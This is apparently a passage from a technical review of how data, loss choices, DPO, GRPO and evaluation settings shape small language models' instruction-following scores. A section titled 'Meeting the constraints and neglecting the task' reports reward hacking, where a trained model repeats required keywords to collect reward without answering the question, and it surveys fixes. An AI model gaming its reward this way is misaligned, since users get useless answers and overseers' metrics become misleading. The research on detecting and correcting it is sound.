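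The result on IFEval was the opposite. In all four combinations, training on the full data produced higher scores than training on Han and Huang's subsets or on subsets chosen by four earlier methods. On Alpaca-GPT4, Llama scored 48.8 with the full data and 42.4 with Han and Huang's subset, and Mistral scored 41.7 and 38.4. On WizardLM, Mistral scored 50.9 and 48.4. The gap was smallest for Llama on WizardLM, where the best subset scored 52.1, still below the full data.

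Han and Huang's result shows that a judge's preference is a poor guide to IFEval scores. They also conclude that instruction following depends more on scale than on the quality of individual examples, but every model trained for three passes over its data, so the full-data models had about ten times as many training steps. They did not report IFEval scores for random 10 per cent subsets, which would have shown whether careful selection helped, hurt or made no difference.

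None of the selection methods checked whether examples contained constraints. A method that favours helpful, varied answers may discard a dull example that teaches a model to keep to a word limit. The full dataset keeps such examples, so its advantage could come from coverage rather than scale. This explanation fits the Olmo 3 ablation, where doubling the data did not improve IFEval scores unless the new examples contained instructions to follow.

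The correctness of the answers is one kind of quality that does seem to matter. *NebulaExp-8B*, from ZTE, found that 7,106 of the 100,000 examples in one training set failed a correctness check. Removing them raised the IFEval score from 81.2 to 83.4. The gain is small and may be partly chance, though scores on two mathematics competitions also rose.

A more recent paper, *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), describes software in which an AI agent diagnoses a model's errors, prepares new data and trains the model again. Its developers ran it for 100 hours on the base version of Qwen3.5 4B to raise the model's IFEval score. The score on held-out prompts rose from 66.7 to 74.5 in the first two rounds. A third source of general instruction data added only 0.2 points.

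A round of narrow training on constraints then lowered the score. The agent went back a step and added targeted examples while keeping the broad mixture. Later it added examples in which the model reasons about the constraints and checks its own answer, and the score reached 85.2. Another narrow round, on precision constraints, lowered it to 83.0. This is a single run with many changes, but the pattern is consistent with the mixture ablations: more of the same general data soon stops helping, and targeted data works best alongside a broad mixture.

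### Which tokens the model learns from

Even with identical data, developers can get different results, because SFT has settings of its own. One is the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which ordinary SFT computes on the answer alone. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave the prompt and the answer separate weights:

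*L* = −(λₚ × *P* + λᵣ × *R*) ÷ *N*

Here *P* is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the prompt's tokens, each given the tokens before it, and *R* is the same sum for the answer's tokens. The weights λₚ and λᵣ lie between 0 and 1, and *N* is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Setting λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1 gives ordinary SFT.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, and its answer has 80 tokens with an average of −1. Ordinary SFT leaves the prompt out of the loss, which is 80 ÷ 80 = 1. If prompt and answer tokens are both weighted at 0.5, the loss is (30 + 40) ÷ 100 = 0.7. The prompt accounts for 43 per cent of that loss, so training also strongly pushes the model to learn what instructions look like.

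Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models in this way, from five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. On IFEval, the best weights averaged 0.48 for the prompt and 0.43 for the answer. Across five benchmarks, ordinary SFT was not the best setting for any of the 15 pairs of base model and dataset. The best weights improved the average score by a relative 6.55 per cent. This somewhat overstates the gain, because they chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks on which they report it.

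They also measured sensitivity to wording with POSIX, an index of how much the probability of an answer changes between versions of a prompt that mean the same thing but differ in spelling, phrasing or format. Ordinary SFT produced the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 pairs. It often left a model more sensitive than the base model, as it did with Llama 3 8B on all three datasets. Lower weights on the answer consistently reduced sensitivity.

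A possible explanation is that ordinary SFT makes a model worse at predicting instructions. In the three base models that Chatterjee and colleagues examined, SFT lowered the probability of the prompts but left the probability of the answers mostly unchanged. They suspect that this makes the model worse at understanding what the user is asking.

POSIX measures probabilities, though, not how often a model follows instructions. A model whose output depends little on its prompt would also change little when the prompt is reworded, which may be why Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate weight on the answer rather than the lowest one. Developers can also address sensitivity to rewording by fine-tuning on reworded prompts.

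### Heavy reliance on IFEval

Most of the evidence for the instruction-data view comes from a single test, IFEval, and this is the view's main weakness. Tülu 3's constraint data covered the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, so part of its gain may come from training on the types tested. The mixture ablations for Olmo 3 and the experiments by Han and Huang also used IFEval as their only test of exact constraints. *NebulaExp-8B* adds scores from the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a broader benchmark. On that benchmark, the maths-only model scored 12.8 points below Qwen's finished model, about twice the gap on IFEval, so IFEval may understate how much technical data harms instruction following.

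IFBench scores are a reason to doubt this view. Ettinger and colleagues report that after SFT alone, the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 9.5 points higher on IFEval than the finished OLMo 2 7B Instruct. On IFBench, which uses unfamiliar constraints, it led by only 0.7 points (27.4 against 26.7), well within the error of a 300-prompt test. The comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT data, because OLMo 2 had completed all its post-training, but a large gain in general instruction following should have been visible on both tests.

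Training can raise IFBench scores when developers target that benchmark. In separate runs that did so, *ImproveAnyTask* raised the same Qwen3.5 4B base model's score from 27.5 to 50.2 within a day. But the agent chose its data to suit the test, as it had for IFEval, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained on one set of constraints would follow another. None of the mixture ablations tested reworded instructions or system messages that conflict with a user's request, so they can't show whether better data makes a model robust or only better at IFEval.

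## The view that preference tuning and reinforcement learning decide

SFT trains a model only on answers it should copy, so the model never sees a sixty-word summary marked wrong for exceeding a forty-word limit. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning also use bad answers. On this view, small models differ in how reliably they follow instructions mainly because their developers carry out these two steps differently.

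The evidence for reinforcement learning is much stronger than the evidence for preference tuning, so the two need separate treatment.

### How DPO learns from one pair of answers

For one prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer, DPO minimises

*L* = −log σ(β × (*C* − *R*))

*C* is the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer since DPO began, and *R* is the same change for the rejected answer. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As Hugging Face explains in its description of SmolLM3, β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays closer to that starting point.

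Suppose a prompt asks for an easy houseplant, in lowercase only. The chosen answer is "a spider plant" and the rejected answer is "A spider plant". The SFT model assigns a log-probability of −5 to the chosen answer and −2 to the rejected one, so the capitalised answer is more likely. At the start *C* and *R* are both 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some training, the log-probabilities are −4 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one, so *C* is 1 and *R* is −3. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.4), or 0.51, and the lowercase answer is now more likely.

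The loss would be the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −6 and −7, because *C* would be −1 and *R* would be −5, so *C* − *R* would still be 4. But the obedient answer would be only 37 per cent as probable as before training. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between two answers, and a model can do that without producing the better one more often.

### What different pairs did to Olmo 3

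Ettinger and colleagues ran DPO with several sets of preference pairs on one 7B checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct. The oldest set came from OLMo 2 and was built by having a pool of models answer each prompt and a GPT model judge the answers. The researchers then tried to modernise this method. A simpler set needed no judge because Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The final set combined these pairs with judged ones.

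| Preference data | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint after SFT) | 83.2 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 84.5 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Updated judge pipeline | 80.8 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 81.9 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 82.3 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Large and small model only | 78.6 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
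| Large and small model plus judged pairs | 83.0 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to general requests over those of a reference model. The final combination more than doubled that score and raised the average by 8.5 points, but it did not change the IFEval score. Only the old OLMo 2 pairs raised IFEval above the starting checkpoint's score, and that 1.3-point gain could easily be noise.

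This gives little support to the claim about preference tuning. A careless choice of pairs can still hurt performance, since the sets differed by 5.9 points on IFEval, but that difference is much smaller than the 16-point gap between the best and worst models in the Olmo 3 comparison.

The pairs of large-model and small-model answers probably failed because they seldom trained the model to follow instructions. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 0.6B scored 62.3 on IFEval, so it met the constraints on well over half the prompts. When both answers in a pair follow the instructions, DPO trains only on their other differences.

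One such difference is length. In a fifth of the large-and-small pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model that learns to prefer longer answers will do badly at keeping to word limits. Ettinger and colleagues reduced the bias in their final data by dropping conversational pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

Adding prompts about a skill does not reliably improve that skill either. About 16 per cent of the prompts in the final preference set asked for precise instruction following, but the IFEval score did not change. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of coding prompts, coding scores fell. They argue that a model learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, which may have little to do with the subject of the prompt.

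### SmolLM3's large gain

Hugging Face got a very different result with SmolLM3. According to its training playbook, preference tuning raised IFEval scores by 15 to 20 points over the SFT checkpoint.

It used APO-zero, a version of anchored preference optimisation (APO), which is a variant of DPO. The APO-zero loss has one term that falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable and another that falls as the rejected answer becomes less probable. In DPO, a steep enough drop in the rejected answer's probability leaves little pressure to raise the chosen answer's, but the separate terms in APO-zero keep that pressure on.

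SmolLM3 can answer directly or reason first, and its team prepared preference pairs for both modes. For direct answers, the team used a Tülu 3 preference set aimed at instruction following. For reasoning, it kept the prompts and generated new answers with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the same two models whose answers lowered Olmo 3's score when Ettinger and colleagues used them alone.

Several differences could explain why the pairs helped one model and hurt the other. Every SmolLM3 prompt in this test came from an instruction-following set, so a small model's failures would more often be failures to follow instructions. Hugging Face also used a different loss. Olmo 3 started at 83.2, after SFT on a mixture with many constraint examples, and had much less room to improve. If that last difference matters most, preference tuning and instruction data have partly the same effect, and the gain from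 one depends on how much of the other came before.

Hugging Face also tested different learning rates and amounts of data. The best learning rate was about a tenth of the one used in SFT, and higher rates damaged the reasoning mode. Varying the amount of data from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs made little difference, although the reasoning mode got somewhat worse above 100,000. The team used 169,000 pairs for the final model.

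A β of 0.1 worked best, and lower values left the model worse than it was after SFT. The playbook describes low values as keeping the model close to its starting point, which is the reverse of how β works in the loss above. The result makes sense under the standard reading, because a low β let the model drift too far and lose some of what SFT had taught it.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

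Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method behind most of the work on constraints, compares several of the model's own answers to one prompt with each other. It works in four steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers to a prompt.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

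Written out, the weighted sum that Pyatkin and colleagues use as the reward is

reward = Σ *vᵢ* × *mᵢ* × *wᵢ*

where *vᵢ* is the checking program's verdict on constraint *i*, and *mᵢ* and *wᵢ* are a multiplier and a weight that let developers make some constraints count for more. Ettinger and colleagues used a stricter rule for Olmo 3, with a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise.

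An invented example shows the difference. The prompt asks for a description of a lighthouse in at most 30 words, without capital letters, using the word "salt" twice. The model writes a group of four answers. Answer A meets all three constraints, B is too long, C uses "salt" only once, and D is too long and has capital letters. Every multiplier and weight is 1.

| Answer | Constraints met | Reward as a sum | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
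|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | +1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Both rules favour A. The sum also penalises D more than B and C, while the all-or-nothing rule penalises all three equally. If A had contained a capital letter, every reward under the all-or-nothing rule would be 0, so every advantage would also be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. With the sum, it would still learn to avoid answers like D.

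Whether the reward gives partial credit seems to matter little, although one might expect partial credit to work better. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares two rewards for GRPO, one for meeting all the constraints and one for the share met. The two versions scored within two points of each other on the paper's instruction-following tests, and neither was consistently ahead.

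Step 4 has a brake. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and *A* the answer's advantage. The quantity that training tries to increase is

min(ρ × *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) × *A*)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If ε₂ is 0.2 and a token in a good answer has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further in that update brings no more benefit. This keeps one lucky answer from changing the model too much.

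Ettinger and colleagues made several changes to basic GRPO. They set the upper clipping limit slightly further out than the lower one, so that training could raise the probability of promising tokens faster. They stopped dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because this gives too much weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. They also replaced groups in which all rewards were equal with newly sampled ones.

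GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, checked whether small models produce any that follow every instruction in a prompt. They sampled up to 64 answers per IFEval prompt from two SFT-trained models, Tülu 3 8B and a 7B reasoning model. The share of prompts with at least one fully correct answer was over 20 per cent higher than the share that a single answer got right. These models could therefore often follow the instructions but did not do so reliably, and reinforcement learning should be good at correcting that.

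### What IF-RLVR needs to work

Pyatkin and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the Tülu 3 8B model after its DPO stage. IF-RLVR raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

The model improved most where it had been weakest. Its score on IFEval's length constraints rose from 68.6 to 89.3, while its score on format constraints rose only from 94.2 to 99.2. On IFBench's constraints on individual words, its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

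A list of conflicts kept the researchers from combining constraints that no answer could meet together. They varied several features of the training prompts:

- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints in a prompt gave better results than training with up to three. IFEval prompts never have more than three and IFBench prompts never more than two, so practising on harder combinations helped with easier ones.
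- **Types of constraint.** The researchers started from 29 new types and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. IFEval scores were highest with all of them. IFBench scores depended less on how many IFEval types the training included.
- **Ranges of values.** A constraint such as "at most *N* sentences" needs a value for *N*. Models that trained on values from 20 to 40 did worse on a test with values from 1 to 20 than models that trained on the test's own range. A wider range that included the test's values worked as well as the exact range, and often better.
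- **Missing categories.** Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out letter case or format barely changed them, and the score stayed as high as 89.65.

The result on ranges is worrying for robustness because the model did not fully transfer what it had learned even when only the number in the constraint changed. Two developers could both train on sentence limits and end up with models that behave differently when a user asks for three sentences.

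Conversations are another place where coverage matters. In a multi-turn version of the task, the user makes a request, the assistant answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on single-turn prompts, multi-turn prompts or both:

| Training prompts | IFEval constraints: one turn | IFEval constraints: rewrite | IFBench constraints: one turn | IFBench constraints: rewrite |
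|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 85.2 | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 90.2 | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Both | 86.6 | 89.5 | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Multi-turn training alone lowered scores by 7.6 points on ordinary IFEval prompts and 11.2 on ordinary IFBench prompts. The mixture avoided most of the IFEval loss and produced the best IFBench scores in both settings. A developer who reports only the usual single-turn IFEval score would choose the single-turn model, which is the weakest of the three at rewriting an answer to meet an IFEval constraint.

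### GRPO against DPO on the same prompts

Programs that check constraints can also sort answers into chosen and rejected ones, so Pyatkin and colleagues could compare DPO and GRPO on the same prompts and constraints. For DPO, they collected answers from five models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. They then paired chosen answers that met every constraint in the prompt with rejected answers that broke at least one, which gave them pairs for 31,751 prompts.

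| Starting point (Tülu 3 8B) | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval. Unlike most of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the pairs used here were designed to differ in how well the responses followed instructions, so poor pairs can't fully explain why DPO improves constraint following less.

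A more likely reason is that the DPO pairs contained other models' answers, while GRPO corrected mistakes that the model itself was making. The comparison did not include DPO on the model's own answers, which would have shown how much the source of the answers matters. GRPO also gave the model more to learn from, because it sampled new groups of answers throughout training.

Pairs were also hard to make for difficult prompts. The best of the five models met all the constraints only 26 per cent of the time, and the models tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts. Of the fully correct answers, 54 per cent were to prompts with a single constraint and 2 per cent to prompts with five.

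On IFBench, GRPO's lead over DPO from the later checkpoint was only 1.3 points, about half a standard error for a test of 300 prompts. A developer who looked only at IFEval would think the choice of method mattered a great deal. Pyatkin and colleagues did reach 44.6 on IFBench from the same starting point in their final run. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, so the smaller set used here may have limited both methods' scores.

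### Olmo 3 stage by stage

The Olmo 3 checkpoints show how the steps add up in a finished model. Ettinger and colleagues measured both 7B versions after every stage:

| Stage | Think: IFEval | Think: IFBench | Instruct: IFEval | Instruct: IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 81.7 | 27.4 |
| DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 82.0 | 29.3 |
| RLVR | 88.2 | 41.6 | 85.6 | 32.3 |

(A separate summary by the same team gives 85.8 for the finished Instruct model on IFEval.)

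DPO slightly lowered the Think model's scores on IFEval and IFBench. Reinforcement learning then raised them by 12.3 and 13.3 points, but raised the Instruct model's scores by only 3.6 and 3.0. Constraint prompts made up 29 per cent of the reinforcement-learning data for Think and 22 per cent for Instruct. The Think run also allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for Instruct, so the amount of constraint data is not the only possible reason for the difference.

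One experiment removed DPO from the sequence. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the Think model scored 82.8 on IFEval without DPO and 82.3 with it, though its average over ten tests was higher with DPO, at 74.1 against 71.9. In the experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues, however, Tülu 3 scored 3.9 points higher on IFEval after GRPO when it started from the DPO checkpoint rather than the SFT checkpoint. But DPO had already raised Tülu 3's IFEval score from 72.8 to 81.1, while it had lowered Olmo 3's.

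How long reinforcement learning continues can matter even more. The only clear comparison comes from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Ettinger and colleagues stopped its run after 750 steps, released the model, and then continued the run to 2,300 steps. IFEval rose from 89.0 to 93.8 and IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1. The team stopped because it ran out of computing time, and scores were still improving. Two developers with the same base model, data and method could therefore differ by 20 points on IFBench because one trained for longer.

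Scores measured after each training stage can't show that reinforcement learning matters more than SFT, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. If SFT had included fewer constraint examples, the later stages would have had more room to improve the scores, as they did for SmolLM3.

### Constraints that code cannot check

Peng and colleagues divide constraints into hard ones, which code can check, and soft ones, such as tone, which need judgement. Their method, VerIF, checks length, format and keywords with code and uses QwQ-32B to judge everything else. Each check returns 1 if the answer meets all the constraints of its kind and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

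The training data started with existing answers to instructions. A language model wrote constraints that those answers already met, such as a style of language. Since at least one answer satisfies each set of constraints, impossible combinations are rare. The dataset has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

They then ran GRPO on the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, which raised its strict prompt-level IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5. The finished Tülu 3 model, trained from the same checkpoint with DPO on about 271,000 pairs and then RLVR, scored 79.7. So a good reward made a large preference-tuning stage unnecessary, at least for this test.

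To see which part of the reward mattered, Peng and colleagues repeated the training with parts removed:

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
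| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5 72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Multi-IF tests constraints over several turns and in several languages, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraint types. Removing the judge lowered scores the most, by 13 points on CFBench. It also lowered scores on IFEval, even though code can check every constraint there.

Peng and colleagues conclude that checking constraints with code alone is a poor basis for training, but their data exaggerates the problem. About 78 per cent of their constraints were soft, so removing the judge also removed most of the training signal. Pyatkin and colleagues reached 85.77 from the same SFT checkpoint with code alone, using data in which code could check every constraint. Code is enough for a benchmark like IFEval if the training data has enough hard constraints. Users also ask for tone and style, and the drop on CFBench is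 more relevant to those requests.

The quality of the judge mattered too. A model trained with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge scored 7.6 points lower on IFEval than one trained with QwQ-32B, which has less than half as many parameters but reasons at length. Peng and colleagues suspect that checking several soft constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning.

As a judge, QwQ-32B needed eight GPUs of its own and took up about 80 per cent of each training step, so the researchers trained a 7B judge on 130,000 of its verdicts. The smaller judge ran on one GPU. The model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 77.1 for a model that used the same 7B judge without this training. A developer with little computing power can therefore use the method, but the resulting model will score several points lower than with the larger judge.

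### Meeting the constraints and neglecting the task

Because the reward covers only the constraints, a model can get the full reward for an answer nobody would want. This problem is known as over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, four keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted sections. The model responds at length by repeating the required words in bold, without ever mentioning flowers or prices.

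The damage also appears in average scores. IF-RLVR raised Tülu 3's IFEval score by 11 points, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The model mostly kept its abilities, losing only 1.1 points on school mathematics and 2.3 on MMLU, but became worse at giving answers that a judge would prefer. GPT-4.1 also rated the model's answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts higher before IF-RLVR than after it, when it wasn't told about the constraints.

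Their remedy adds a reward model, a separate model that rates how good an answer is in general. Let *V* be the reward for constraints and *S* the reward model's score. The final reward is:

- *V* + 1 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is 7 or lower
- *V* if *V* is 0 or lower

They chose 7 because it was roughly the reward model's average score. For a prompt with one constraint, a good answer that follows the constraint gets a reward of 2, a poor answer that follows it gets 0.5, and any answer that breaks it gets 0. A string of keywords that satisfies the constraint is still rewarded, but now much less.

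The model with this reward scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to where it had started, and 86.1 on IFEval, still 5 points above the starting checkpoint. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval but understates the loss on IFBench, where the model scored 30 and kept less than a quarter of the 19-point gain. It had trained for 1,100 steps, and a longer run might have recovered more.

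Ettinger and colleagues found that mixing different kinds of training prompts is another remedy. When they trained Olmo 3 on constraints alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. When they added mathematics, code and general conversation, and used a judge model to score the conversations, its IFEval score rose about as much and its AlpacaEval score stayed high. The model trained on the mixture earned less reward during training than models trained on a single kind of prompt, but it did no worse on the tests afterwards. The researchers suggest that the mixture makes rewards harder to exploit.

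In VerIF, Peng and colleagues raised a Tülu 3 model's AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0, but they started from the SFT checkpoint, which was weak at conversation. The finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in their tests. Their result shows that instruction-following rewards can improve a model that is weak at conversation, but not that the rewards would leave a stronger one unharmed.

Rewards for other skills can also undo instruction following. After releasing SmolLM3 without reinforcement learning, Hugging Face used it to train the model's direct-answer mode on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct solutions. The model improved at mathematics, but it also began to write long chains of reasoning, including phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check", so the setting for direct answers nearly stopped working.

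A length penalty fixed this. Answers up to a first limit lose nothing, answers beyond a second limit lose 1, and the penalty grows steadily in between. With limits of 2,500 and 3,000 tokens, an answer of 2,750 tokens would lose 0.5. Hugging Face found the best balance with penalties in this range, and the model still nearly doubled its earlier score on a 2025 mathematics competition.

### Recipes from 2026

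Much of the newer work tries to keep the gains of IF-RLVR without making models neglect the task. One approach changes the training tasks. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) have models draft a document from a topic and an outline, with constraints that apply only to particular sections. Code checks some constraints and a judge checks others, and the reward also covers the document itself. Goldstein and colleagues report that training on these tasks leads to much less reward hacking than training on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues published.

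Another approach is to change the reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies the problem in Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B and Tülu 3 8B, using the 95,373 prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released. It proposes a correction, CALIF, which uses sample answers and the probability that a reference model assigns to an answer's text. A model that has not learned to exploit the reward should assign a very low probability to a page of repeated keywords, which would make such answers easier to detect.

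*ImpRIF* (2026) uses a broader reward to train 4B and 8B Qwen3 models. It combines constraint checks with rewards for sound reasoning, consistency with the earlier conversation and general quality.

Developers can also change the order of training stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a larger model, puts reinforcement learning on constraints before the other reinforcement-learning stages because this stage can lower scores on tests of human preference. A later stage with a reward model restores those scores with a negligible effect on instruction following. *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts the constraint stage after reinforcement learning on code, and includes conversations in which the model must follow its system message throughout. The two recipes differ in too many other ways to show which order is better.

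*STAIF* (2026), which optimises the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint in stages, reports the best scores for an 8B model among these recipes. Its model averaged 92.0 on IFEval and 52.7 on IFBench across the strict and loose scores at both levels, compared with 90.8 and 43.0 for GPT-4.1.

Because several teams have started from this one SFT checkpoint, it offers an unusually direct test of how much the later stages matter. The table gives the average of the four IFEval scores, with the first three rows from Peng and colleagues' measurements:

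| Training after Tülu 3 8B SFT | IFEval average |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0 |
| Tülu 3's own DPO and RLVR | 83.8 |
| VerIF | 88.1 |
| STAIF | 92.0 |

All four models have the same size, pretraining and SFT, yet their scores span 18 points, slightly more than those of the seven models in the Olmo 3 comparison. This is the best evidence that the last stages of training can produce gaps as large as those between models from different developers. But each recipe also used its own prompts and constraints, so a supporter of the instruction-data view could attribute part of the spread to data introduced in those stages.

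## The view that much of the gap comes from measurement

According to the measurement view, much of the gap between two small models' published scores comes from chance and from how testers run the benchmark. To run IFEval, a tester has to choose a chat template, a way of picking each token, a maximum answer length and which score to report. The evaluation harness, which is the software that prompts the model, collects its answers and scores them, has defaults for many of these choices.

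### Strict and loose scores

Few papers give more than one of IFEval's four scores, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives both strict and loose scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct, before and after four kinds of preference tuning. CPO is the paper's own method, and R-DPO and SimPO are earlier variants of DPO.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Strict | Loose | Difference |
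|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.35 | 39.56 | 7.21 |
| DPO | 34.01 | 40.67 | 6.66 |
| SimPO | 33.83 | 42.81 | 8.98 |
| R-DPO | 34.57 | 43.62 | 9.05 |
| CPO | 35.12 | 43.99 | 8.87 |

Switching between the strict and loose criteria changes every score by more than any training method does. It also reverses the order of DPO and SimPO, with DPO 0.2 points ahead on the strict score and 2.1 points behind on the loose one.

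The table labels the scores only as strict and loose. Nine of the ten match a whole number of prompts out of 541 (32.35 per cent is 175 prompts), so they are almost certainly prompt-level scores. Instruction-level scores would be higher.

### Chat templates

A model trained with a chat template may do much worse without it. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 SFT mixture scored 30.9 on IFEval with its template and 16.5 when the prompt contained only the instruction. The base model scored 18.0, so leaving out the template hid all the benefit of fine-tuning.

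A version fine-tuned and tested without any template scored 31.4, about the same as the version that used one both times, so the template itself isn't what makes a model follow instructions. The paper concludes that models do best on tasks like IFEval when the test format matches the training format. But with a template picked at random from several, the score was 53.4, far above the matched conditions, which fits this conclusion poorly.

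The wrong format does not lower every score. Without its template, the fine-tuned model scored about the same on MMLU and nearly twice as high on HumanEval, a coding test, rising from 16.5 to 30.5. A tester who checked the setup only on MMLU or HumanEval would not notice that it was greatly lowering the IFEval score.

The scoring method affects some models' results more than others'. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions: letting the model write its answer, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The choice changed scores by 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. The 56-point difference came from combining a template with an incompatible scoring method, and three compatible setups differed by only 2 points.

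IFEval always scores written answers, so this particular mismatch can't occur there. Still, the result suggests that a poor setup can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores.

Base models are also a problem because many have no chat template. Pyatkin and colleagues left the base models' scores before IF-RLVR blank for this reason. Other researchers do report IFEval scores for base models, but those scores partly depend on the format each tester chose.

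### System messages and the case of Rnj-1

Some chat templates insert a default system message when the tester does not supply one, so two testers may send different text to a model while both believe they are sending only the IFEval prompt. There is less evidence about how much this matters for IFEval than about how much templates matter.

One case shows that even the recommended system message may not be enough to reproduce a developer's scores. Ettinger and colleagues tested Rnj-1 Instruct, a model from the company Essential AI, and then left it out of the Olmo 3 comparison because their scores were too far from the company's own:

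| Test | Olmo 3 team | Essential AI |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics competition) | 16.1 | 43.3 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 64.8 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 79.3 | 83.5 |

Rnj-1 tended to write programs even in reply to IFEval prompts and safety questions, and the Olmo 3 setup does not run code for conversational tasks. The team used Essential AI's recommended system message for turning this behaviour off, but the scores stayed low. They decided that Rnj-1 behaved like a specialised coding model and excluded it, as they had excluded Qwen's coding models.

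That was a reasonable decision, but a less careful team might have published the low numbers. Readers would then have thought the model was bad at mathematics, when the main problem may have been a mismatch between the model and the harness.

### Decoding and length limits

Decoding settings determine how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns. The main setting is temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at 0 the software always picks it.

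Sampling temperature matters for constraints because one slip can break them. Suppose a prompt forbids commas, and at each of 100 places in the answer the model gives a comma a probability of 1 per cent and one permitted token 99 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the answer contains no commas only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.6, the probability of a comma at each place falls to about 0.05 per cent, and the answer contains no commas 95 per cent of the time. At 0, it never contains any.

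Real answers are less tidy than this example. Testers also often add a second setting, top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. With top-p at 0.95, the software would never pick the comma here.

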